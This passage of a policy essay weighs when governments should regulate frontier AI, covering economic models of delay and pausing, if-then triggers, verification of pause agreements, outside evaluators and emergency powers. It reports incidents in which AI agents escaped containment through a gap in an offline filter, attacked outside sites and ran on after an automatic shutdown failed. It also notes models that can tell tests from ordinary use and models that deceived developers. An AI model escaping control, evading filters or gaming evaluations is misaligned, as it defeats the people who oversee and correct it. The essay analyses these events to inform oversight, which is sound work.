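With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the limit is 0.03/0.93, or about 3.2%, so the government should act now if the measure costs less than 3.2% of the harm. With q = 0.05, the limit falls to about 0.55%. For a harm of $100 billion, the government should pay up to about $3.2 billion for an early measure if q is 0.3, but only up to about $550 million if q is 0.05.

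Nobody has a good estimate of p, the chance that the danger from advanced AI is real, but a government can calculate how high p must be to justify a measure's cost. If the measure costs 1% as much as the harm and q is 0.3, acting early is worthwhile when p is above 3.3%. If q is 0.05, p has to be above 17%.

The value of q depends on the institution as well as on the danger. Suppose a real harm takes ten years on average to strike after the truth is known, and is equally likely to strike at any moment. A government that needs one year to respond will be too late about 10% of the time. One that needs four years, the average for the 16 American rules that the Government Accountability Office followed, will be too late about 33% of the time. With p = 0.1, the limits are then about 1.0% and 3.5%, so the slow government should be willing to give up more than three times as much for an early measure.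 In this example slowness is a reason to start sooner, although people who think governments are slow sometimes conclude that they should stay out of the way.

### When the early measure may be a mistake

The example assumes that the early measure always works and does no lasting damage. Suppose instead that an unnecessary measure leaves a permanent loss L, perhaps because an industry moves abroad before the government repeals it. Suppose also that the measure works only with probability a, and that if it fails the government is in the same position as if it had waited. Acting now is then better when

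c + (1 − p)L < ap(qH + (1 − q)c)

Suppose p is still 0.1, q is still 0.3 and the harm is still $100 billion. A permanent loss of $2 billion lowers the most that the government should pay from $3.2 billion to about $1.3 billion. If there is no permanent loss but the measure works only half the time, the most it should pay is about $1.6 billion. If there is a permanent loss of $2 billion and the measure works only half the time, the expected permanent loss is $1.8 billion and the expected saving is at most $1.5 billion, so the government should wait even if the measure itself is free.

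In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the general principle with the example of a natural area that someone wants to develop. Development destroys the area for good, but a preserved area can still be developed later. If people expect to learn more about what the area is worth, developing it now also gives up option value, which is the value of being able to use what they learn. This holds even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

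For AI, option value can favour limits on companies, since nobody can recall published model weights. It can also favour delaying rules, since a new licensing agency can be hard to abolish. Option value is zero if people will learn nothing in the meantime, or if what they learn would not change their decision. So anyone who appeals to it should say what they expect to learn.

Institutions can often run a pilot instead of choosing between acting now and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can install an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. Suppose the system costs $100,000 and will be worth either $90,000 or $130,000, with equal probability. Installing it now earns $10,000 on average, while waiting and installing it only if it proves to be worth the higher amount earns $15,000. If the two possible values are $60,000 and $160,000, installing now still earns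 $10,000 on average, but waiting earns $30,000. Greater uncertainty therefore makes waiting more attractive. A pilot also lets the company decide later, and it beats waiting whenever what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari is an investor writing about companies, but the reasoning also applies to governments. A testing institute is a kind of pilot, because it improves later decisions without restricting anyone.

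### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, after which the new technology does damage in proportion to its capability in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at first whether the disaster will happen, but each year without it makes it seem less likely.

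A sector should adopt the new technology when

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss is the present value of everything the sector loses if it is stuck. In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, μ is still about 13% after ten years without a disaster and 8% after twenty. Sectors should adopt in order from safest to most dangerous.

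A technology that improves faster should, after an initial period, spread more slowly if the damage it could do would exceed what it produces. This is partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Rapid growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a delay of a few years gives up only a small part of them. Full adoption takes about 40 years when the technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%.

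The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The model discounts the future at 4% a year, so a permanent loss is worth 71 times the first year's loss if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%, because 3.8% is so close to 4%. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

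In this model, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax can correct that, but a single rate for all sectors delays adoption everywhere without changing which sectors adopt first. AI-generated disinformation, for example, may be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy, so the company would adopt the technology early when society would want it to adopt late. A uniform tax is enough only if the sectors that do the most harm to society also suffer the most harm themselves. Otherwise, regulators need a different tax for each sector or a temporary ban in the most dangerous ones. The right tax eventually falls to zero only if people learn about the danger faster than the technology improves.

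The model doesn't cover an event like the escape of OpenAI's agents, because it assumes that the technology does harm only in sectors that have adopted it.

The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. Gans (2024) starts with the same uncertainty about which harms will occur, but lets regulators learn from actual use. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. Learning from use works better for harms like biased hiring than for loss of control, where the first evidence might come too late.

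### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth. In the simpler of two models, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People should keep using AI until

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

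The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is the value of a year of life divided by average annual consumption. In the United States these are roughly $250,000 and $40,000, so the ratio is about 6. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises towards 10.

How long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, they should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling as income rises, which economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start.

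In the second model, people face the risk once, when they adopt AI, instead of every year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. The coefficient of risk aversion measures how quickly extra income loses its value.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

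With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite income would justify only a small risk, because people's wellbeing is already fairly close to its upper limit. Better medicine would justify a much larger risk. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and in this model extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does.

Jones's models are about whether to accept a given risk, not when. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until further safety work can no longer reduce the risk before deciding whether to accept it. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extended the analysis to pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, and in the corrected version pausing was the best choice for some input values.

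### The best date for superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the question as one about how long people can expect to live. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Suppose superintelligence would end ageing, so that everyone faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect another 1,400 years. If it has a chance x of killing everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

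(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls continuously at the rate r, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

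| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk that everyone dies starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait in the model is 9.4 years. The risk is still about 19% at that point, but another year of waiting would lose more expected years of life than it would save.

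The best launch date in the model sometimes changes abruptly with the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately. But if people discount each later year of life by 3%, it is best to wait 29 years, because the distant centuries of extra life no longer count for much.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best plan is usually to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. If researchers can also test the system, they do better to base the launch date on the results than to fix it in advance, launching soon if the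 system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it fails.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew strong objections. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's acceleration of AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied to critics in the paper's online discussion that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one.

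Another problem is that life expectancy is an average. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would also raise it, though hardly anyone would find that acceptable. Jones's models have the same feature, and Jones acknowledges that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.

### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

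The best length of a delay and the best time to pause both depend on how much safety researchers can achieve with the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who has to write the rules without knowing this. The regulator promises that the danger in any month will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late. The second promise is meant to keep a foreign rival from taking the lead.

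Gan takes the main inputs from the judgements of Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. In the model, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If the lab uses all its computing power for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them take at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus a permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), no policy can meet both the danger ceiling and the delay limit.

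The lab can come fairly close to that limit by spending the first year entirely on safety research and then following its original schedule a year late. Because computing power doubles every six months, the lab then needs only an eighth of its computers for improving capabilities, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

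Gan's scenario favours an early pause, while Bostrom's more detailed model favours a late one. If everything researchers learn from early models also protects people from later ones, a 12-month pause works best at the start, where it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the earlier knowledge stops being useful. The best pause then begins in the tenth month and leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Amodei addresses the same question when he argues that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, and researchers could test his claim by checking how well safety methods from older models work on newer ones.

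### Why a pause gets harder to verify

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival state. Suppose two countries agree to pause and one is six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy from the leader as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so if the trailing country waits two years before cheating, it can catch up in less than six months.

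The other country then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to monitor more closely to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot work even at the start.

Gan assumed the payoffs behind these figures, so the exact months mean little. The mechanism is still plausible wherever computing power keeps growing, and it strengthens the case in "Pacing the Frontier" for preparing tools in advance, especially cheap ways to verify a pause. An agreement that also limited new data centres would probably last longer.

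### What drives the different answers

Bostrom's recommendations depend heavily on leaving out future generations. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, instead weighs the danger from AI against other threats to humanity's survival. Suppose those threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove them. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 38 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is about 1% instead of 19%. The case for waiting is weaker if the other threats are larger. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk only if AI is dangerous compared with all other threats combined.

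Giving the future more weight doesn't always favour caution, though. When Jones gives it more weight in the case of infinite income, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if AI does not improve medicine. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too. But this assumes that nobody would ever lower the death rate without AI. If people could get the same medicine more safely a century later, giving the future more weight would be a reason to wait.

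Risk aversion matters most when the benefit of AI is money. In Jones's first model, raising the coefficient of risk aversion from 1 to 2 cuts the period of AI use from 40 years to four and a half. Acemoglu and Lensman find reasons for caution even when people are not averse to risk, because some of the damage is permanent and people can learn by waiting.

Adoption is slow in Acemoglu and Lensman's model partly because learning is slow. Ten years without a disaster lower the probability of one only from 20% to 13%. Good tests could provide the same reassurance much sooner. According to a 2026 result by Koh and Sanguanmoo, cited by Gan, regulators who don't know how they will learn about a danger get the best worst-case guarantee from a speed limit that they adjust as evidence arrives.

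Extra time may also be dangerous. In Bostrom's basic model, the danger comes at launch, so researchers can safely study a finished system before then. In Gan's model, a system is also dangerous while it exists, an assumption supported by the escape of OpenAI's agents. If safety research continues at its usual pace in Gan's model, a pause that begins after about month 16 of the 18 increases the total risk. A late pause is much safer if the developer also shuts down or closely contains the newest system.

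### What the models leave out

In the models of Acemoglu and Lensman, Jones and Bostrom, one decision-maker can usually set the pace for the whole world. A real government controls only the companies within its reach. If it slows them while a rival continues, the world gains less time than these models assume, and the danger may come from somewhere else. Gan finds that two rules, a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before a lab may use its newest model for research, lower the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one worldwide. Both rules slow the leader late in the race, when models are very capable and the rival can catch up. A treaty could avoid this, but Gan's treaty model includes only two countries and leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military secrets.

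The models also assume that rules work as intended. In Gan's first paper, the lab always obeys. Bostrom lists ways a real pause could go wrong. It might come so early that people refuse a more useful one later, or it might exempt the military and so push research into secret projects. Computing power and better methods might also accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. *Radical Optionality* acknowledges that governments have often regulated new technologies badly, and mentions the argument that too much regulation of nuclear energy deprived the world of cheap, clean power.

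In the two-step example, a badly made rule has a low *a* or a high *L*, and either can outweigh a strong case for acting early. Nobody has measured these values for AI rules. Governments could start by recording what each rule was meant to achieve, what it cost and whether it worked.

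## Can institutions act faster without acting worse?

An institution can respond faster if it settles the hard questions before an event, or if it lets a small group make the decisions during one. But people who decide in advance may prepare for the wrong event, and a small group may use its power badly or keep it too long. AI companies have been trying some versions of these approaches on themselves since 2023, while drug regulators and bank supervisors have used others for much longer.

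### How a trigger works

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Karnofsky works through an example of a trigger, or if-then commitment. The example concerns a model that could replace the expert adviser an amateur would need to make a chemical or biological weapon. Under the commitment, the developer may release such a model only in a form that reliably keeps determined attackers from getting this advice. It must also secure the model's weights well enough that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal them. If it cannot do both, it should not release the model or even store it, so it would probably have to pause training once tests showed that the model was close to having this ability.

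It would be too dangerous to run the ideal test, which would compare amateurs trying to make the weapon with the model's help against a group working without it. Testers can instead give volunteers similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions that an expert adviser could answer. Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through the real work, so a model that answers badly is probably safe, but one that answers well may or may not be dangerous. Developers can allow for this uncertainty by acting when a model comes near the threshold instead of waiting until it has clearly crossed it.

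OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a real trigger for hacking, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the first model to set it off.

| Part of the trigger | Karnofsky's example | OpenAI's rule for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Questions and laboratory tasks on which an expert adviser could help | Hacking evaluations and other evidence about the model |
| Threshold | An amateur with the model has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon | "Critical": the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own |
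| Measure | Safeguards that defeat a determined attacker, and weights that terrorists cannot steal | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Who decides | The company, or a regulator if the rule is law | An internal advisory group recommends, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them |

### OpenAI's trigger in practice

Outsiders cannot hold a company to a safety threshold if they cannot tell whether it has been crossed. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, one level below Critical for hacking. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who wanted to know how the Critical threshold worked if such an attack did not cross it. The article also reports the view that the threshold might require a more severe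 kind of flaw.

On 7 August OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might warrant a Critical rating. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and put many of its training and testing jobs on hold until they could be moved to more secure systems. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. The trigger did lead to measures that delayed work on the model, but the company's own leaders judged whether those measures were sufficient.

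The framework was also becoming outdated. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of it was from 2023, when many of its concerns were theoretical, and that OpenAI was rewriting it.

Thresholds can also be gamed. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Some AI models can already tell a test from ordinary use, so a regulator that relied on scheduled tests could be misled in the same way, even if the developer was honest.

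*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines what people might have promised in 2020, such as a pause if AI seemed to deceive its developers. Models have since done this or come close, and development has continued. People may have good reasons to revise a condition once they understand the behaviour better. But if they revise every condition just as a model meets it, the conditions will never lead to action. A company could guard against this by publishing any change, with its reasons, before it tests the next model.

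### Promises to pause under competition

Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pause development if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

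Anthropic did follow other parts of the old policy. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards against weapons advice that the policy prescribed. Those safeguards cost money, but the company could keep selling the model. With a long pause, it would have lost its place among the leaders, and it dropped its promise to pause before any test result had required one. One company's decision can't prove a general rule, but it suggests that a voluntary trigger is least reliable when the promised measure would help competitors most.

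In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for its latest models, and kept its largest planned run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic, citing a 186-page risk report, considered a pause on its own most capable models unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but OpenAI had just had a very public accident, which probably explains its pause better than either company's written policy does.

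### How quickly can a company stop a model?

OpenAI's next pause came after an internal research model escaped on 20 September. The model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot through it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

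OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to pause again as AI develops. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access.

The company has also built a central off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the switch halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and is designed to do so even if the switch breaks down. With this switch and the same alert and acknowledgement times as in September, the escaped model would have run for about 19 minutes at most instead of almost three hours. Nearly all of the remaining delay comes from noticing the problem, so further gains depend on better monitoring.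 That is expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

OpenAI could stop within hours because it controls the computers and needs nobody's permission. For the same reason, it alone decided when it was safe to resume.

### Outside evaluators on two sets of terms

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

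METR had been working inside Anthropic since August when it published an assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that evidence had been redacted, but readers cannot check most of its reasons. A government inspector with a legal duty of confidentiality could use such evidence without publishing it.

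OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November and gave each a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

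In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

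The objection in both cases is that the company can end the arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and closer social ties to AI companies than the law would allow an auditor. These criticisms are correct if METR is judged as a regulator. But METR's team published a useful finding within three months of starting work, much sooner than a new agency could hire its first inspectors. Governments could keep that speed by giving existing evaluators public funding and a legal right of access, so that a company could no longer dismiss them.

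### Powers delegated to an expert agency

Legislators can set a goal and let an agency make the detailed decisions. The EU's AI Act gives developers extra duties if they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it lets the European Commission change that number without a new law. Parliament or the member states can block the change within three months. Amodei's waiting period would also leave a decision to an agency, which could lengthen it.

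American drug law shows how fast delegation can be. Congress lets the Drug Enforcement Administration ban a new drug for two years, with 30 days' notice, if the agency finds an imminent hazard. Makers of illegal fentanyl kept altering the molecule to escape each ban, so in February 2018 the agency temporarily banned the whole family of related substances, including ones that nobody had yet made. Researchers complained that this made it harder to study possible medicines. Congress repeatedly extended the ban, so it never lapsed, and made it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after the agency acted.

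An agency may come to serve the industry it regulates. Carvão and colleagues point out that this can happen without corruption, if the companies know more than the officials or hire them later.

The US Federal Aviation Administration lacked the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorised some Boeing employees to do this work on its behalf. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators found that some of these employees had failed to pass on important safety information to the regulator. An AI agency that could not match the industry's salaries would be tempted to rely on the companies' staff in the same way, so its budget and pay scales matter as much as its legal powers.

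American legislators would also have to define those powers clearly. Since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. A review clause leaves the law in place but requires someone to reassess it. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 2*, also describes sunrise clauses, which work like triggers by delaying the start of a law until certain conditions are met. All three let legislators act on incomplete evidence and correct the law later.

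A useful law can lapse through neglect, even when almost nobody in Congress wants it to. Since 2007 the US government had inspected factories that held dangerous chemicals, to stop terrorists from stealing them or blowing them up. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator objected to passing the extension quickly. The programme expired, and the inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 sites.

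Renewal can also become a habit. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. The deadline forced a debate and led to some new safeguards, but it removed few of the powers.

Whether a law should expire by default depends on which would be worse, ending it too early or keeping it too long. A power to halt an AI company's work is open to abuse, so it should end unless legislators renew it. A duty to report accidents does little harm if it stays in force too long, so a review clause is enough. Under the review clause in California's SB 53, the state's technology department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, including the one for frontier models.

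AI companies have asked for this kind of repeated revision. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, urges governments to adopt agreed safeguards now and strengthen them as capabilities grow. The plan is sensible if legislators return to the law, but a busy legislature may consider the subject closed once it has passed something. A fixed date for the next vote would help ensure that they return to it.

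### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product on a limited number of real customers for a limited time, while the regulator relaxes some rules and watches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016. It accepted 24 of the 69 companies that applied to the first round, and 18 of those 24 carried out tests. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that companies raised about 15% more capital after they entered. This is good evidence that the sandbox helped companies, but much weaker evidence about whether customers were safer or the regulator wrote better rules.

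Utah uses a similar arrangement for AI. Since January 2026 it has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew some prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before the system may work alone. This lets the state learn from a small trial before it decides whether AI should prescribe.

The EU's AI Act originally required every member state to open at least one AI sandbox by August 2026. Sandboxes suit products whose mistakes are small, visible and limited to the people in the trial, which rules out a frontier model that might escape from the trial. A regulator that has helped develop a product may also be reluctant to criticise it afterwards.

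### Soft law that hardens

Companies can adopt a voluntary rule in weeks, and legislators can make it binding after people have seen how it works. Karnofsky (2024) argued for this order in AI, because the field is too young for anyone to design good risk management on the first attempt. He thinks companies should publish imperfect measures early and keep improving them.

Safety frameworks for frontier models have followed this path. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to write them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the 12 frameworks that followed and noted that new laws were making them part of reporting requirements. California's SB 53 made such a framework compulsory for large developers from January 2026, about 19 months after Seoul and roughly half the time the EU needed to pass the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now describes the company's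 practice in terms of both California's law and the EU's.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about Anthropic's revised policy, partly defends weak promises by arguing that a precaution companies widely practise can influence the law even if no company has permanently committed to it. If politicians want strong rules, they can use voluntary practice as a minimum to build on. If they don't, it may be the best protection available.

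Soft law is weakest in the period before it becomes binding. Margan recalls that companies facing vague environmental standards often advertised improvements they had not made. Stelling and colleagues graded AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other dangerous industries because nobody could easily tell what the companies had committed to. If legislators copy such a framework into law, they may also copy its gaps, as California did when it largely let developers decide what their frameworks contain.

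The safety case may be the next practice to become a firm requirement. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also acknowledged that these documents are not yet as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear power.

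### Emergency powers in a pandemic

Since 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to authorise a medicine in a declared emergency before there is enough evidence for full approval. Two of its 2020 authorisations had very different results.

In March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for patients in hospital with COVID-19. President Trump had promoted the drug, and no large randomised trial had tested it. Trials then found no benefit, and the agency withdrew the authorisation in June.

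The US Food and Drug Administration published its standard for Covid-19 vaccines before the trial results came in. In October 2020 it told manufacturers to follow trial volunteers for a median of at least two months after their last dose. Pfizer, whose trial had enrolled about 44,000 people, applied on 20 November. Outside experts reviewed the data at a public meeting on 10 December, and the agency authorised the vaccine the next day. The review took 21 days instead of the usual eight months or more.

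Officials had removed waiting time rather than tests. Manufacturers ran stages of research at the same time, and governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The agency also kept watching for side effects afterwards. In April 2021 it recommended pausing the use of another vaccine, made by Johnson & Johnson, after six reports of a rare clotting disorder among the almost seven million people who had received it.

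Frontier AI has no equivalent of a two-month follow-up rule that every developer knows in advance. A government could write one, such as a minimum number of hours that outside testers must have with a model before release. The vaccine case would be a poor guide to deciding whether to stop a model, though, because a drug stays off the market until the regulator allows it, while an AI company can usually release a model unless someone intervenes.

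### Emergency powers in a financial crisis

In September 2008 the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to spend $700 billion on bad mortgage assets, with no court review of the Treasury's decisions. The House of Representatives rejected a revised bill on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply. On 3 October Congress passed a longer version with a special inspector general, an oversight panel and an end date. The two weeks of argument produced much better safeguards but also caused some market panic.

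The government soon used the money in ways few people had expected. It bought shares in banks instead of mortgage assets, which probably worked better, and later rescued two carmakers. But its power to make new commitments ended in October 2010.

Britain took three days to pass the law that nationalised Northern Rock, a failed bank, in February 2008. The law's power to take over banks lasted only one year. That deadline gave ministers a reason to consult on a permanent system, which Parliament put into law in February 2009. When the American parent of Silicon Valley Bank UK collapsed in March 2023, the Bank of England used the permanent law to sell the British bank to HSBC for £1 over a weekend. Depositors kept their money, and Parliament didn't have to pass an emergency law.

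Other emergency laws have outlived their purpose. Britain passed an anti-terrorism law three months after the September 2001 attacks, and in October 2008 used it to freeze the assets of Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank that nobody suspected of terrorism. President Carter declared a national emergency in 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. The hostages came home in 1981, but later presidents kept renewing the emergency for more than forty years.

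In August 2026, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. As under the British bank law, such a power could last only a short time at first, with a duty to propose a permanent version before it expires. The order against Claude Fable 5 in June had no such limits.

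### Is speed undemocratic?

People affected by a decision usually have less say when officials make it quickly. Parliamentary debate, public comment and court review all take time, and they often reveal mistakes or interests that officials had overlooked. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow discusses a January 2026 Pentagon order to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. Enow warns that democracies which abandon their checks to compete may win the race and lose the system of government that made their inventions possible.

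One reply is that a society can deliberate first and act quickly later. Enow suggests that elected representatives set the limits and let standing expert bodies make fast technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. The Bank of England's weekend sale was legitimate in this sense because Parliament had debated 14 years earlier who could take over a bank, on what grounds and with what compensation.

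The appeal to advance approval is weaker when the event differs from the one people debated. No member of Parliament who voted for the anti-terrorism law in 2001 could have meant to approve its use against a bank in a financial crisis. Officials can honestly claim advance approval only if the law describes the situation they face, and a court should be able to decide whether it does.

The public has debated company triggers even less. Voters had no part in choosing OpenAI's Critical threshold or in deciding which safeguards were sufficient for Astra. This is a minor problem when a company stops its own work, because stopping mainly hurts the company and its customers. It is more serious when the company decides to continue, because the public then bears a risk it never discussed.

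Advance approval can also become outdated. In 2009 Parliament could predict fairly well what the next failing bank would look like. Legislators who vote in 2027 on a power to halt AI training will know much less about the laboratories of 2030, so that power should come up for renewal sooner than a banking law would.
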